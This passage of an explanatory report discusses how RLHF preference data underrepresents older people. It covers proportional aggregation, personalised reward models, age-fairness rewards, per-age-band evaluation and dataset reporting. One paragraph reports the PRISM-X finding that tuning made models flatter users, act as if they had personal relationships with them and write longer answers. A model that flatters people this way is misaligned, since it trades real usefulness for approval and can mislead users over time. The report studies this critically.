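| B | 47.5% (against A) | 40% |
| C | 18% (against B) | 15% |

The limits add up to 118%, so the model gives each answer at least 1/1.18, or 85%, of its true share of favourites. But it also writes C 15% of the time, even though C might be nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can recover the exact shares from pairwise comparisons alone, because different populations can produce the same win rates.

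They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard RLHF always chose the same film, which beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. The proportional method's choices won 60% of the time, but it chose every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first. Developers can adjust a setting to get results between these two. In a test with a language model and simulated raters who preferred different styles, the method made results more proportional and lowered the win rate by less than one percentage point. It needed about as much computing as RLHF and more than direct tuning.

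Because the method ignores group labels, it reproduces the pool's mix of preferences. A developer whose pool has 5% older raters would still need to weight their ratings first. Users also get their answers by lottery, so a 75-year-old who wants step-by-step instructions might get them on Monday and a brisk list on Tuesday.

### Adapting to the user

A model that adapts to each user can give older and younger people different answers, but it is difficult to find out what a particular person wants.

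A developer could tell the reward model about the user. Elle tried this with open reward models and American survey questions, using prompts that covered 12 traits, including age. The prompts described a person, asked the reward model to answer as that person would, or included a survey question about the person's background with its answer. Most reward models fitted the target groups better without these prompts, and the prompts' effects were small. In a separate test of stereotypes, prompting made two of five reward models more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely. Those reward models are several years old, but the results suggest that adding "the user is 75" may not make a reward model score answers as a 75-year-old would.

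Training on the user's own choices is more promising. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that summarises a person's tastes as a short list of numbers, based on several of their comparisons. The reward model uses this list to score answers, and the language model learns to respond differently to different lists. The system can work out a new user's list from a few comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) extends the method to general preference data for language models, and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) develops it further, again using few comparisons per person.

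A developer can learn more about a person's preferences from a few of her choices than from her age. Suppose there are two kinds of people, one that picks step-by-step answers over brisk ones nine times out of ten and one that does so one time in ten. If older people as a whole pick step-by-step answers 80% of the time, 87.5% of them must be the first kind. The odds that a 75-year-old is the first kind are therefore 7 to 1 before she has made any choices. Each brisk answer she picks divides those odds by nine, so after two there is about an 8% chance that she is the first kind. Real people don't divide so clearly into two groups, so a real system would need more comparisons.

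The table compares the methods in the running example. The last row assumes these two kinds of people and a system that has correctly identified each user's kind.

| Method | Model writes A | Younger users get their preference | Older users get their preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older raters weighted to 25% | 95% | 68% | 23% |
| Proportional mix after the same weighting | 57.5% | 53% | 46% |
| Worst-off group, with the midpoint at zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |
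| Adapting to known age | Only for younger users | 70% | 80% |
| Adapting to known personal taste | Only for users who like it | 90% | 90% |

Personalisation has done less well with real people than this suggests. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each person talked with four versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model, and the second had a description of the person in its instructions. The researchers had tuned the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and the fourth on the same ratings with a learned summary of each person's tastes.

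People preferred both tuned models to the standard one and to the one with a description. The personalised model did only marginally better than the model tuned on everyone's ratings. Tastes may have changed in the two years since the original ratings, which covered only about five conversations per person on average, so richer or more recent data might have helped. Still, the results suggest that most of the benefit came from the shared ratings, so it matters whose ratings are included.

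Tuning also made the models flatter people more, act more as if they had a personal relationship with the user, and write longer responses. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could be harmful over time. A model that learns from an older person's choices could become very agreeable without becoming more useful.

### The objection to adapting by age

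Adapting answers to a user's age treats people as typical of their age group. In the example, a model that gives B to every older person is wrong for one in five of them. Some would find the change in treatment itself insulting, much like elderspeak.

The system must also know the user's age, and guessing it makes the results worse. Suppose the system guesses from how people write and is right 80% of the time for both age groups. About 7% of daily chatbot users in the United States are 65 or over. Out of every 1,000 daily users, the system would correctly label 56 older people as older and mislabel 186 younger people as older. Of all the people it labeled as older, only 23% would be 65 or over, and 58% would prefer A.

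Learning from individual choices avoids both problems, since the system doesn't need to know anyone's age. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues also favoured methods that ask for their judgements or stated preferences over ones that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. A chatbot could ask, "Would you like all the steps now, or one at a time?"

This reply is convincing for regular users but weaker for newcomers, who have made no choices yet. Many older people are newcomers. The personalised model in *PRISM-X* serves people it has no data on by using a general profile learned from all the raters. If most of those raters are young, an older newcomer starts with young people's defaults and may give up before the system learns anything about her. Personalised systems therefore still need older raters in the shared data.

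### Fair answers about age

A model can be fair in how it talks about older people without having learned what they prefer. Cao, Cheng and Wang (2024), in *AGR*, worked on the first problem. They took questions designed to reveal stereotypes and rewrote them to ask about young, middle-aged and old people. They then trained models with a reward that adds up the quality of the answers about each group and subtracts a penalty for differences between groups:

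reward = total quality − λ × total difference in quality

The number λ sets how much weight the reward gives to unequal quality. One model's accuracy on questions about old people was 83.7% with this reward, up from 78.8% with ordinary RLHF. The gap between its accuracy on questions about young people and old people narrowed from 4.7 percentage points to 2.5.

Five annotators, whose ages the paper doesn't give, judged the quality of the training answers. Their ages don't affect the formula, because "old" describes the person in the question. A model trained this way might stop assuming that a 70-year-old can't use a computer but still answer her in a style she dislikes. Developers should therefore report tests for age bias separately from tests of whose preferences the model follows.

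### Testing the reward model by age

The first check on a combined dataset is whether the reward model predicts older people's choices. Before training, the developer sets aside some older and younger raters, together with everything they judged. If the same raters appear in both training and testing, the reward model can do well by learning their habits. Accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with the held-out raters' choices.

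This takes more older raters than many pools have. Measuring accuracy to within about four percentage points would require all 75 older raters in the earlier example, even if each made 40 comparisons, leaving none for training.

Comparing a reward model's accuracy across age groups can mislead when members of one group agree with each other more than members of another. Suppose 80% of older raters and 70% of younger raters share their group's majority view. Those percentages are the highest accuracy that any single ranking of the answers could reach for each group. A model that is right 66% of the time for both groups is four points below the maximum for younger raters and 14 below it for older ones, so it serves older people less well. A group with lower accuracy can also be better served than another if its members often disagree.

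To estimate a group's ceiling, several of its members have to judge the same pairs of answers. With few raters, the share who chose the more popular answer overstates the ceiling. If three people judge a pair on which their group is evenly split, the more popular answer gets 75% of their votes on average, when the real ceiling is 50%. A better estimate is how often each person's choice matches the majority choice of the others in the same age band, ideally ten or more others. For a personalised model, the ceiling is how often people repeat their own choices when they see the same pair again.

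The developer should report separate results for people aged 65–74, people aged 75 or over, and prompts that older people wrote, to show whether the data lacks older people's prompts or their judgements.

### Trying the tuned model with older users

A reward model that predicts choices well can still lead to a language model that people dislike, because tuning magnifies small differences in the reward model's scores. The final check is a blind trial in which older people use the tuned model.

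To test whether older raters made a difference, the developer would tune two copies of the same language model, one on ratings from a typical young pool and the other on ratings from an age-balanced pool. Both pools would rate the same prompts and make the same number of comparisons. Older and younger participants would then use both copies for their own tasks, in random order and without knowing which was which. If 60% of older people prefer the balanced version, the trial would need about 195 older participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the true figure is 55%, it would need about 780.

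Testing younger participants would show whether the change made the model worse for them. The developer should also record whether people got the photographs back or paid the bill, and ask them again after a few weeks, since Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions favour flattery. Simulated participants would be a poor substitute. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, it ranked the models roughly correctly overall, but it matched individuals' judgements much less well than people matched their own.

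Nobody appears to have published a trial like this, or measured what older users gain when a model learns from age-balanced data. *PRISM-X* comes close in some ways. Its training data included ratings from 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matched to the census by age, and real people preferred the resulting models to the standard one. But it didn't test a version tuned on a young pool, so the improvement could have come from the extra ratings. The main results also combine participants of all ages.

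*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* includes the comparison that *PRISM-X* lacks, but for other groups. The researchers tuned separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The models in each pair differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points in how toxic or emotionally aware their answers were. When raters disagreed, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. A language model scored the answers, so these results don't show whether each group preferred the model tuned on its own ratings.

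The researchers left age out because it had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness, the two qualities they used for training. But participants aged 51 to 60 rated answers as less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. The reported difference was 40.6%, which probably refers to the odds of a higher rating. Much ordinary preference data records helpfulness, so an experiment on age could reasonably start with those ratings.

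### What a dataset report should include

Most of these checks are impossible for outsiders unless the developer publishes some basic facts. A useful report would state:

- the population the model is meant to serve;
- how many raters and how many comparisons came from each age band, with at least two bands above 65;
- how the developer learned raters' ages, and how many are unknown;
- where it recruited older raters, and in which countries;
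- how many raters in each band it removed, and why;
- how often each band called a tie, and what happened to the ties;
- any weights, with the effective sample size overall and the number of people behind each band's results;
- the reward model's held-out accuracy and estimated ceiling for each band;
- how much of the preference data came from user feedback or AI feedback, where rater ages may not exist.

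In a small pool, a developer can protect raters' anonymity by merging age bands that have only a few people, as long as it discloses the merge in the report.

The law requires only part of this. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document where their training data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for bias. They must show this documentation to regulators on request and publish a shorter summary of the training content. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act goes further and requires data that suitably represents the people on whom the system will be used. Ordinary chatbots don't usually count as high-risk. Neither set of rules specifically requires companies to record raters' ages, so a company could meet its documentation duties without publishing an age table.
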